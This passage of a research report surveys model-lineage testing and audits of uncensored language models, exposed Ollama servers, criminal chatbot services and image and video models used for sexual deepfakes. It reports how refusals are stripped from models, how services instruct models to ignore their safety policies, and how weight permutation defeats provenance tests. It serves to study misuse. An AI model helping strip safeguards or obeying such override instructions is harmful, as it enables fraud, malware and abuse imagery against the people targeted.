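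Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2. A census that relied only on declared parentage would probably have treated Miqu as a separate lineage.

Someone can defeat the exact test by rearranging a model's units without changing its output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first realigns the units. It still detected the relation after they retrained individual blocks of a model from scratch, and it can compare models with different architectures. Its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed. Neither test shows which model came first. *SELF* (2025), another weight-based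 method, recognised heavily fine-tuned models that some earlier fingerprints had missed.

Investigators often have no access to the weights, for instance when a website only lets users send prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare outputs instead. They give a suspect model and a possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then test whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with unrelated control models.

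On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the relations the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. This took 3,000 prompts per model, or about 500 when the researchers chose the prompts more carefully. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported relations that were real fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included more specialised models. The test can also miss a real relation after heavy retraining, or report a false one when models have similar training data.

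Tests based on outputs can still work on merged models. The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) recognised 64 of 70 merged models made partly from Llama 3. Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. Nikolić and colleagues leave it out of scope, and *Stemma* (2026) likewise assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests, but they need a lot of resources and a record of the order in which the original developer used its training data.

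Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, leaves no trace of the other model in the new model's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random weights. Comparing outputs might reveal a resemblance, but it would be hard to tell whether distillation or similar training data caused it. A harmful ability can therefore pass between lineages without any weight-based method detecting it.

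### Filling gaps from cards and configuration files

Sometimes a model's card names the parent in its text rather than where it should be declared. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a method that takes the first model mentioned in the text as the parent, and it was right for 54% of 2,055 derivatives. A method trained on the network of links between models ranked the right parent first in 44% of cases. Reading the card takes almost no effort, but it fails when the card is blank and repeats any false claim the card makes.

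Configuration files help fill in other missing fields. Software needs the configuration file to load a model, so it is usually present even when the model card is empty. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which lacked a licence or a description of how their makers had derived them. The researchers trained classifiers on the names of the settings in the configuration files and on the repositories' tags. The classifiers identified the model type correctly in 97.7% of cases and the intended task in 91.3%.

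Filling in how each model was made raised the number of lineage chains with complete labels from 31,795 to 131,788. The method can label a known link between a parent and child as a fine-tune or a quantization, but it does not find missing parents.

### How missing parents widen an estimate

Suppose a study finds 1,000 derivatives and can identify the parents of 600. Of these, 300 come from family A, 180 from B and 120 from C. Family A's share and the HHI depend on which families the other 400 come from.

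| Assumption about the 400 | A's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50% | 0.38 |
| Each is an unrelated original | 30% | 0.14 |
| They even out the three families | 33% | 0.33 |
| All come from A | 70% | 0.54 |

With no further information, A's share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the HHI could be from 0.14 (equivalent to about seven equal families) to 0.54 (about two). A census that treats untagged models as originals gives the lowest value for both the share and the HHI.

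If a family has a share s of the models with known parents, and a fraction m of all models have unknown parents, the family's true share lies between (1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m. The range is as wide as the unknown fraction, so with 6.3% unknown it is 6.3 percentage points wide. If all of the 71% of Hugging Face models without a recorded link were derivatives, a family with half of the linked models could have from 15% to 85% of the total.

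Checking a random sample can narrow the range. Suppose researchers test the weights of 100 of the 400 unknown models, trace 50 to A and 30 to other families, and get no answer for 20. A's share of the unknown models is then between 50% and 70%, which puts its overall share between 50% and 58%. Allowing for sampling error widens that to about 46% to 62%, still less than half the original range. Researchers can also concentrate on the models people use most, as Longpre and colleagues did when their annotators searched cards, repositories and papers for parents. Blank fields therefore affect their download-weighted results less.

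### What the present accuracy supports

Roughly 80% accuracy is good enough to describe broad patterns across large populations of models, if researchers report a range and check a sample by hand. Errors within a family matter less when the question is about the whole family. But weights alone don't define a family, because models of different sizes in one series may have started from separate random weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) treats such models as a separate category from models with a common base.

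Hosts could use weight comparisons to find likely re-uploads of banned models for a person to review. At two minutes per model, about five computers running continuously could check the roughly 100,000 new models Hugging Face receives each month, except adapters and models in unsupported formats. Automatic removal would be much riskier. The method raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but its true error rate could still be nearly 3%, which could mean almost 3,000 wrong matches a month.

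In a legal dispute, a strong result from the weights is good evidence that two models share an origin, but it doesn't establish who copied whom or whether a licence allowed it. A raw similarity score is weaker evidence, as a 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model showed. According to *modelDNA*, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in Pangu Pro's weights and those of a Qwen model, against about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the derivation, the group's analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party was able to rerun it. Because 5% to 10% of positive results from tests based only on outputs are wrong, such tests can justify an investigation but should not decide its outcome.

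## Audits of uncensored text models and where they run

Three research teams have counted the uncensored language models on Hugging Face, with totals ranging from 8,608 to 12,360 repositories. Many of those repositories hold compressed copies of models that someone else uncensored. The gaps in declared parentage also affect these counts, because the teams relied on names, tags and model cards to identify each model and its origin.

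### Many makers, few repackagers

10a Labs made the most recent count, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, that people use to label models without refusals. They also collected everything published by 15 accounts known for such models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the results and counted 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 malicious training datasets.

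At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. The 22 most active accounts made 31% of the originals. Repackaging was more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, but three of them produced 52% of the copies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is about 0.14 for copies grouped by account, the same as if seven accounts had made equal numbers, and roughly 0.01 for originals.

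The three accounts may belong to only two groups, because the owner of one claims to be on the team behind the largest. Those two accounts made 40% of the copies. The third made 11% and has since disappeared from Hugging Face. These accounts are an obvious place to intervene, but removing them would have a limited effect because copies exist elsewhere.

Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but one maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies in total, or more than nine each. The other originals average about two. Demand probably explains part of this difference, since the largest repackager takes public requests and has some 3,000 discussions on its request page. The number of copies may therefore be a better sign of what users want than the number of originals.

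In late 2025, a developer released a tool that automates removing refusals, and production of uncensored models then rose sharply. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool was probably not the only cause. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. People made the rest, around 155 a month, in other ways, and that is still well above the earlier average. That average also doesn't show any growth that had already happened by late 2025. However, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that growth had been slowing in the months before the tool appeared, which makes a large effect from the tool more plausible.

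Apart from the unchecked classifications, the main weakness of these figures is that 10a Labs counted repositories, not unique sets of weights. One model can appear in several repositories at different levels of compression, so the 8,164 copies represent far fewer different models. 10a Labs also collected everything from 15 prolific accounts, which probably makes production look somewhat more concentrated than it is.

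### Why the totals differ

Lin and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models in data up to July 2025. They started with 17,104 candidates and built a graph linking them to one another and to the datasets their makers had used. They then trained a classifier on 2,436 models they had labelled using descriptions and tags. The classifier judged each remaining model partly by the models and datasets linked to it, which could help when a model's card didn't mention refusals but listed a training dataset full of harmful answers.

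This method classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74% for searching for telltale words and 85% for asking a Llama model to read the metadata. The Llama result gives some idea of how inaccurate a language model can be at the task 10a Labs gave to GPT-5, although GPT-5 is a much stronger model.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
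| Repositories counted | 12,360 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Selection | Search, then GPT-5 | Search, then a classifier using links between models | Search terms, minus other types of model |
| Compressed copies | 66% | 75% | About 48% |
| Models that never had safety training | Excluded | Included | Included if a search term matches |

The last row matters a great deal for downloads. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with about 20 million downloads. Seven official releases by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads in the dataset. People use those models for all sorts of purposes, so the download total is a poor measure of demand for uncensored models.

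Sokhansanj's search is also broad because its terms include "roleplay", which matches models for interactive fiction that may refuse requests as often as any other model. The search results were not filtered with a classifier to remove these models.

The first two audits nearly agree once copies and merges are excluded. Lin and colleagues found 2,168 models that someone had uncensored by training or by editing the weights directly. The monthly average from 10a Labs implies about 1,960 originals by the end of October 2025. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the audits used different definitions and dates, but both suggest that the five-figure totals derive from a few thousand modified models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported more than 6,500 models with uncensored tags in July 2026. This later count falls between the two kinds of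 total because it relies on tags.

The models generally behave as their labels suggest. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the others with 19.2%. In a similar test by Lin and colleagues with 55 requests, uncensored models complied with 69% and censored ones with 23%. Compressed copies in that test complied about as often as the models they came from (68% against 72%), so compression seems neither to restore refusals nor to reduce them further.

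Sokhansanj also found that the top five accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top twenty had 85.8%. The article's abstract instead gives "over 60%" as the share of the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts rather than five. The largest account, with 21.5% of downloads, is also the largest repackager in the 10a Labs data, which came from a different search.

### Family shares

10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models to Western base models and 38% to Chinese ones. For each group, it also reported the leading families' shares of the models whose family it could identify. Multiplying a family's share by its group's percentage gives the family's approximate share of all the modified models.

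| Family | Calculation | Share of uncensored repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38% × 80% | 30% |
| Llama | 57% × 52% | 30% |
| Gemma | 57% × 17% | 10% |
| Mistral | 57% × 15% | 9% |

This assumes that models with no identified family follow the same pattern as the rest. The HHI is then about 0.2, the same as for five families of equal size. The four families in the table account for nearly all of that, and the remaining families could add at most about 0.02.

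The estimates depend heavily on this assumption. The chart of leading families covers 8,817 of the 11,635 originals and copies, so as many as 24% may have no identified family. In that case, a family with an estimated 30% share could have anywhere from about 23% to 47%. The shares also count copies, so they give extra weight to families that repackagers favour.

Pooled data covering more than two years don't show that the leader changed. Chinese base models' share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Sokhansanj found the same trend, with Qwen's share rising from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%.

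Individual makers differ a good deal in which base models they use. One of the most prolific used Chinese models for 61% of its originals, while two others used Western models for 83% and 69% of theirs.

### Comparison with all derivatives

Qwen is not over-represented among uncensored models. If it still supplies 80% of the Chinese ones, it accounts for between 34% and 41% of recent uncensored repositories. Lambert and Brand found that it accounted for at least 40% of all new derivatives since May 2025, so its share of uncensored repositories is at most about equal to its share of all derivatives, and probably lower.

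Llama may be over-represented among uncensored models. If it still makes up 52% of the Western models, it has supplied 25% to 30% of recent uncensored repositories, compared with about 10% of all new derivatives. Hugging Face's own totals for 2026 also suggest over-representation, since uncensored Llama and Qwen models are about equally common even though Qwen has around two to two and a half times as many derivatives overall.

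Some of that excess probably comes from how models are counted. Lambert and Brand leave out repackaged copies, while 10a Labs includes them, and repackagers may still be copying uncensored Llama models from 2024. Hugging Face's totals, which seem to go by immediate parent, may also undercount Llama. If a real excess remains, Llama's older hobbyist community seems at least as likely a cause as weak safeguards. In Sokhansanj's tests, modified Llama models were among those that still refused most often, although 20 models are too few to settle the matter.

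Uncensored models are about as concentrated by family as derivatives in general. Their HHI of 0.2 is close to the minimum of 0.18 for all new derivatives since May 2025 and well below the 0.49 for February 2026. These comparisons mix different periods and counting rules, so they can rule out a huge difference but not a moderate one.

None of the three audits publishes counts by checkpoint. 10a Labs groups models by family, and Lin and colleagues by architecture. Sokhansanj separates some generations, such as Qwen2 and Qwen3, but not the checkpoints within them. Laufer and colleagues ranked individual base models across Hugging Face by their number of direct children, so the data for a count by checkpoint exist.

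Sokhansanj's figures for model size give a rough upper limit on the share of uncensored derivatives that come from any one checkpoint. Most derivatives have the same number of parameters as their base model, so no checkpoint can have many more uncensored derivatives than the most common size has. That size is 8.1 billion parameters, with about 1,750 repositories, or 20% of the total. Several checkpoints are about that size, including at least three from Llama 3 and 3.1, so the leading checkpoint's true share is probably well below 20%. Missing or wrong sizes in the metadata could raise the limit somewhat, but one checkpoint could be dominant only if there were many such errors.

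### Applications that use uncensored models

10a Labs also searched for applications on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It found 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

The increase began before the removal tool came out and coincided with Ollama's registry becoming easier to use. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while 14% point to a direct download from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use one line of uncensored models that has a default place in Ollama's registry. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that use depends more on convenience than on the supply of models.

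Another 110 references in the projects' code or instructions are to Telegram, a messaging service where users only have to message a bot. One commercial service paid for an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to it. Other accounts have since made 73 copies of the model.

10a Labs labelled 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous. Two security professionals reviewed 229 such projects by hand for Lin and colleagues. They judged 14 of them, or 6%, malicious and most of the others benign tools for running a model locally.

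Different definitions probably explain much of that gap. All 14 projects that Lin and colleagues called malicious were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Those two categories make up a similar share of the 10a Labs data, 92 of 1,643, but 10a Labs also found 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. These groups total 358 projects, so at least 53 of the 411 that 10a Labs counted as malicious must belong to other groups, such as general chatbots. A security tool can serve a defender or an attacker, and its GitHub description often doesn't show which. The 25% is best read as the share of projects that look malicious from their descriptions.

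Most of these projects probably have few users. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of seven each. The 109 projects that use one maker's models have 37% of the stars but make up less than 7% of the projects. The number of projects, like the number of models, can therefore be a poor measure of how much the models are used.

### Exposed Ollama servers

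Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS security researchers scanned for these open servers with Censys, a company that maps the internet, and reported the results in *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and about 13% of the servers accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings.

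Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. The order was the same by number of servers, sightings or days online, so a few very active machines cannot explain it. Operators also seem to keep older models for a long time, since Llama led even though Qwen had already overtaken it among new derivatives. At least 72% of the compressed models used the kind of 4-bit formats that repackagers supply.

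In the scan, 40,694 servers, or 23% of the total, had both Llama and Qwen2 installed. If one of those families became harder to misuse, the operators of these servers could switch to the other, which they already have.

The ranking does not show which families people misuse, because it includes ordinary models as well as uncensored ones and covers only servers whose owners left them open, perhaps often by mistake. The researchers found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but they could see only the instructions that servers exposed. Such instructions do not change the model's weights.

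The main danger on most of these servers may come from outsiders. An attacker can use an open server to write spam or phishing messages while its owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half the servers offered models that could call other software, which might let an attacker do more than generate text. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Carrier Management (2026) that some of the use was legitimate and "some obviously criminal", but the scan doesn't provide a figure for either.

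### Models behind criminal services

Investigators can sometimes identify the model behind a service. These cases are much closer to actual harm than upload counts are, but they are few, and researchers mostly find services that advertise.

Lin and colleagues examined 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored chat. They used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify models behind 65 of the sites, 52 of which used open-weight uncensored models. Sexual role-play was by far the most common service, offered by 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers class both services as malicious, though sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries.

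One site with more than 14,000 active users had reportedly offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. It had renamed two uncensored models, derived from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the new names hid the models' origin from customers. Its more expensive subscriptions added closed models such as GPT-4.

Lin and colleagues also searched three criminal forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty of these listings promoted applications, and in the others, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the commercial criminal chatbots.

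Open-weight models have been part of this market from the beginning. One of the first well-known criminal chatbots appeared in July 2023 and reportedly used GPT-J 6B, according to Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks. Lin and colleagues list GPT-J among the models that never had safeguards, so the chatbot's operator had none to remove.

By 2025 some services offered a selection of models. Simonovich (2025), a researcher at Cato Networks, traced one service's models to derivatives of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen2 and Reka Flash 3, which handled tasks such as writing, translation, coding and reading images. The operators ran them as compressed copies through Ollama and gave five of the six models the same long instruction to comply with illegal requests. SC Media reported that the maker of one of the Llama derivatives originally intended it for uncensored fiction and role-play. Three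 of the four families are among the most popular, but Reka Flash is not, so criminals don't depend entirely on the models that most modifiers use.

Other services rely mainly on closed models. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that researchers at ThreatDown traced to xAI's Grok. They found Grok named in the service's code, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok when asked. The service added an instruction for the model to ignore its safety policies. The code also listed Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for specialist tasks.

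Rapid7, another security company, concluded that most criminal services in early 2026 used manipulated prompts, commercial services behind a new interface, modified open-weight models or some mixture of these, rather than building their own foundation models. Of the 52 sites that Lin and colleagues identified, 71% also offered models with safeguards or closed models. Restricting one model family would still leave operators like these with other suppliers.

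### Popularity, harm and legitimate use

The number of uncensored models on a host is weak evidence of harm, partly because many have hardly any users. All 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's data had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of one official Qwen model, though the host gave no download figures for about 10% of the repositories. Even a model with few downloads can be used to do a lot of harm, since one person with one copy can scam thousands of people.

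Nobody records what people ask a model on their own computers, so most reports of individual misuse are anecdotes. Michigan Public cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. One such case could matter more than a million harmless downloads, but it would not show up in any ranking of models.

Most of the models are advertised for sexual, fictional or general use. Of those Lin and colleagues found, 30% were labeled for sexual role-play and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity. The labels reflect what makers advertise, which can do little to limit later use, as when the criminal service adopted a fiction model.

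People have ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Safeguards sometimes block harmless questions, and writers may need violent or sexual scenes. Security researchers study attacks in order to prevent them, and people interviewed by Michigan Public say that police could use such models to simulate a terrorist attack. It would be a mistake to count R1 1776, one of the most-liked models on the list by Lin and colleagues, as a tool for cybercrime, because the company Perplexity made it so that DeepSeek-R1 would answer questions that Chinese censorship rules out.

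Some companies now advertise that their models don't refuse requests. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that a startup in Palo Alto had released a model and was marketing it as one that "doesn't say no". The startup built it on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month earlier.

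## Audits of image and video models used for sexual deepfakes

Many of the models behind sexual deepfakes do one narrow job, such as teaching an image generator what a particular actress looks like, whereas most uncensored text models are general-purpose. Researchers have counted these narrow models and the wider group built for any sexual content. One team has also traced deepfakes to the models that produced them. The studies reach different conclusions about which base models matter most, mainly because their definitions of misuse vary.

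### Models of real people

Civitai is the main host for customised image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model there tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

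In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted adapters using Civitai's flag for models of real people instead of the "Celebrity" tag. They found 33,804, or 15% of all adapters on the site in January 2025. After merging duplicates and discarding names they could not confirm, they identified 8,243 different people. Their adapter count is close to the one based on the "Celebrity" tag, which suggests that both are fairly reliable for openly labelled models.

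Neither total is a count of models for NCII. Of the models that Hawkins and colleagues found, only 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise that use. An adapter with an innocent description can still produce such images. Of 2,083 models of real people that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women.

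Those 2,083 models of real people came from a comparison of two families, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux from Black Forest Labs. The comparison covered 15,349 reasonably popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face with either family in their names. Of the Flux models, 29% depicted real people, against 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion models. Flux made up 61% of the models of real people and 23% of the others, an over-representation by a factor of 2.6.

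Part of that gap comes from timing. Flux appeared in August 2024, when making such adapters was already an established hobby, while the Stable Diffusion total includes two years of earlier models. Choosing models by name may also have skewed the sample, since an uploader can name an adapter after its subject alone. Openly sexual models made up similar shares of the two totals, 4.8% for Flux and 3.7% for Stable Diffusion. Flux seems to have appealed to users because it reproduced people well.

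### Models built for harmful uses in general

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) ran a broader census with data up to May 2026. They merged the prohibitions in seven hosts' usage policies into ten categories, including sexual content, likenesses of real people, violence and copyright infringement. They drew 99 search terms from these categories and used them to search the seven hosts and an archive that publishes no content policy.

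The searches returned 42,906 candidates. GPT-5 read each model's page, first to check that the model generated images from text and then to label any prohibited uses it advertised. This left 23,947 models. In a sample of 500 that two experts also labelled, 88% of GPT-5's positive labels were correct, and it found 94% of the uses the experts identified.

A model counts as harmful here if it advertises something that at least one host restricts, and some hosts restrict even suggestive poses. About 76% of the models were for sexual content, and 38% were for copyrighted characters or similar material (a model can be in several categories). Only 935 (4%) were for likenesses of real people.

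That is far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai alone. One likely reason is that Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, a year before Wang and colleagues finished collecting their data. Their search also used only ten terms for this category, and GPT-5 missed some names that uploaders had disguised. The census is therefore a poor source on NCII, though it is a good one on sexual models in general. It also counts every version of a model, and every copy on another host, as a separate model, and hosts had mirrored 41% of the total from one another.

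Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models and 18 of their base models with the same 34 harmful prompts, and had another AI model score the images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts in the category they were built for. Base models can evidently produce a good deal of harmful material already, so removing the specialised models would leave much of that ability in place. But a base model usually can't depict a specific private person, because its training data usually contained no images of them.

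### Why adapters depend on their base model

For each layer that it changes, a LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices to the base model's weights:

W′ = W + BA

W is the layer's original weight matrix, and A and B are the matrices in the adapter file. The product BA must have the same shape as W, so an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't fit Flux or SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model. Even where the shapes match, training fits BA to a particular W, so the adapter works best with that base model and models closely related to it.

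A text fine-tune runs on its own, but image models are normally modified with adapters, which need a base model to run. Adapters made up 94% of the 232,164 items that Wagner and Cetinic found on Civitai and 95% of the models in the *Monet* census.

Adapter users also depend on the library of adapters that other people have made for the same base model. Someone who moves to an incompatible model loses that library until somebody retrains it. Retraining a single adapter is a small obstacle, since Hawkins and colleagues cite a tutorial that puts the training time at as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. At that speed, one such computer would need about 350 days to retrain all 33,804 adapters of real people. A hundred volunteers with similar computers could do it in under four days, if they still had the photographs. By December 2024, four months after Flux came out, 44% of its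 adapters on Civitai depicted real people, so this lock-in doesn't last long when a better model appears.

A fine-tune can become the base that adapters depend on, as has happened with fine-tunes of SDXL. Other developers trained SDXL heavily on illustrations to make Illustrious, Pony and NoobAI, and modifiers now build adapters for those models directly. The *Monet* census counted 1,341 models with SDXL listed as their base and 12,905 with one of the three fine-tunes. Wagner and Cetinic list Pony as an exception to the popular models that descend from Stable Diffusion, but Wang and colleagues place it in the SDXL line.

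The choice of root changes the measured concentration a great deal. These figures cover the 92% of models in the census with a known base:

| How the bases are grouped | Largest group | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Each named base separately | Illustrious, 36% | 0.23 |
| SDXL together with its fine-tunes | SDXL line, 64% | 0.47 |
| All versions of Stable Diffusion together | Stable Diffusion, 86% | 0.75 |

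Wei and colleagues found that derivatives on Hugging Face seldom replace their parent models as the base for later work. SDXL is a large exception. Stability AI's original choices shaped every model in the line, but a safeguard in its next model would not affect people who work with Illustrious, an SDXL derivative. The developers of popular fine-tunes are now at least as important a point of influence as Stability AI.

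### Over-representation and its baselines

The significance of the 86% share depends on how common Stable Diffusion is among image adapters in general. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study on finding adapters made for child sexual abuse material, provides one possible baseline. In its survey of 63,288 image adapters of all kinds on one large host, 69% were based on Flux models and about 25% on Stable Diffusion, including the SDXL line.

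Against that baseline, Stable Diffusion is over-represented in the *Monet* census by a factor of 3.5, while Flux, with 9% of the models, has a ratio of 0.13. For models of real people, the data from Hawkins and colleagues gave Flux a ratio of 2.6. Both results can be right, because the census consists largely of sexual and copyrighted characters, many of them drawn. It also comes mostly from Civitai and the archive, where the mix of base models may differ considerably from that of the surveyed host. Without a baseline from the same host and period, a ratio like 3.5 depends more on where researchers looked than on the model.

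In their comparison of ten video families, all with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, Kamachee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking both shares from the same kind of source. These are the ratios for the four families they single out:

| Family | Reddit forums | Model listings | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
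| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

On Reddit, Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the hits in three sexual forums and 40% in three general ones. Wan is also over-represented in model listings, so the evidence against it is fairly consistent, while the evidence against Stable Video Diffusion comes only from the forums.

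A footnote in the same paper gives lower Reddit ratios, 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. Both are 55% of the main figures, which would be expected if the footnote's ratios are raw hits in sexual forums divided by raw hits in general forums, without converting either to shares. If so, the 1.04 does not mean that people use Stable Video Diffusion for sexual content only in proportion to its popularity. The footnote's figure for xAI's closed Grok model, 0.58, would also rise to about 1.06 on the main scale. Wan's ratio is 2.4 times Grok's on either scale.

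A Reddit search hit may be just a question or a complaint, and short names such as "Wan" and "Cosmos" can match unrelated posts. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual videos by searching for three explicit words, so they missed any video without those words. They also found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms often associated with NCII, but they acknowledge that such a term in a model's name is not a clear sign of its purpose.

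### From models to finished deepfakes

All these studies use models or sexual content in general as a stand-in for actual NCII. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined the deepfakes themselves. They collected everything posted over 41 days in early 2026 on a message board where people request sexual fakes, and identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each video and each fully synthetic image. They left out 2,363 photographs in which only the clothing was altered, because the detector could not reliably trace them.

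The detector attributed 42.4% of the images to Stable Diffusion (the paper's abstract has 42.7%) and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. The stand-ins were therefore right about which models led but overstated their lead. Stable Diffusion accounted for 86% of the models in the *Monet* census, about twice its share of real deepfake images, and Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai.

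These shares come from one board and one detector. The detector always outputs a most likely source, and it may misattribute output from a heavily modified model to another family. Cui and colleagues also treated every video as a sexual deepfake after checking a sample of 200, of which over 98% were AI-generated sexual content. Even with these limits, the shares reflect the harm much more closely than a count of models does.

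The study also found a serious gap in the audits of adapters. About 56% of the deepfakes depicted people who were not celebrities, yet nearly all the sexual adapters of specific people that users shared on the board were of famous women. SDXL produced 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the others, probably because so many celebrity adapters exist for it. Newer image and video tools can work from a single photograph, without an adapter of the person, so someone who targets a classmate or colleague may leave no trace on a model host. Removing adapters of named people would therefore do little for most of the victims in these data.

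Audits of public hosts also miss adapters that users keep private. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's own report that users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024. Wagner and Cetinic found 221,304 on public display there in January 2025, a count that includes adapters from earlier years. At least half of the adapters trained in 2024 were therefore not on display. Many were probably failed attempts or harmless private projects, but nobody outside the company can check.

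Other users make images without downloading a model. Wang and colleagues found a commercial service that lets customers run 3,928 of the models in their census online. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes both commercial web tools and open-weight models as ordinary means of making sexual fakes. Some of those tools run closed models. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, more than a hundred times what they found on the board in 41 days. "Sexualised" is a broader category than their own, but interventions on open-weight models cannot reach all of this misuse.

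### Uploaders, requesters and hosts

The 34,439 celebrity models came from 2,804 Civitai accounts. Half of those accounts uploaded one model each, together accounting for only 4% of the models. The most active account uploaded 975, so banning it would have removed only 2.8% of the models. Since no account had a larger share, the HHI by uploader is at most 0.028, which is equivalent to at least 35 accounts contributing equally.

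The *Monet* census has a similar pattern, with 14 of its 7,372 developers making more than 100 models each. However, counting accounts may hide some coordination. Wang and colleagues looked for models that shared contact details, payment pages or other links, and found 398 connected groups covering 21% of the census. The largest group had 668 models across three hosts and advertised 914 completed commissions. Payment and contact services might be able to disrupt such a business even when it uses many accounts.

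Demand is also spread across many users. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 requests on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025 in which users offered payment for a model or an image. Most asked for a LoRA adapter. The study identifies 323 requests for depictions of real people, including 289 for depictions of women. The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of these 323 requests. Their Gini coefficient was 0.45, compared with 0.41 for non-sexual requests and 0.37 for sexual ones. With only 323 cases, these differences are too small to show that deepfake requests come from an unusually small group of users.

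Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual. This is probably an undercount, because the AI model that sorted the requests refused to process explicit pictures, which left Ghosh and colleagues to rely on titles and descriptions for the most explicit posts. Sexual requests paid about six dollars on average, so few people can have made a living from them through the official system.

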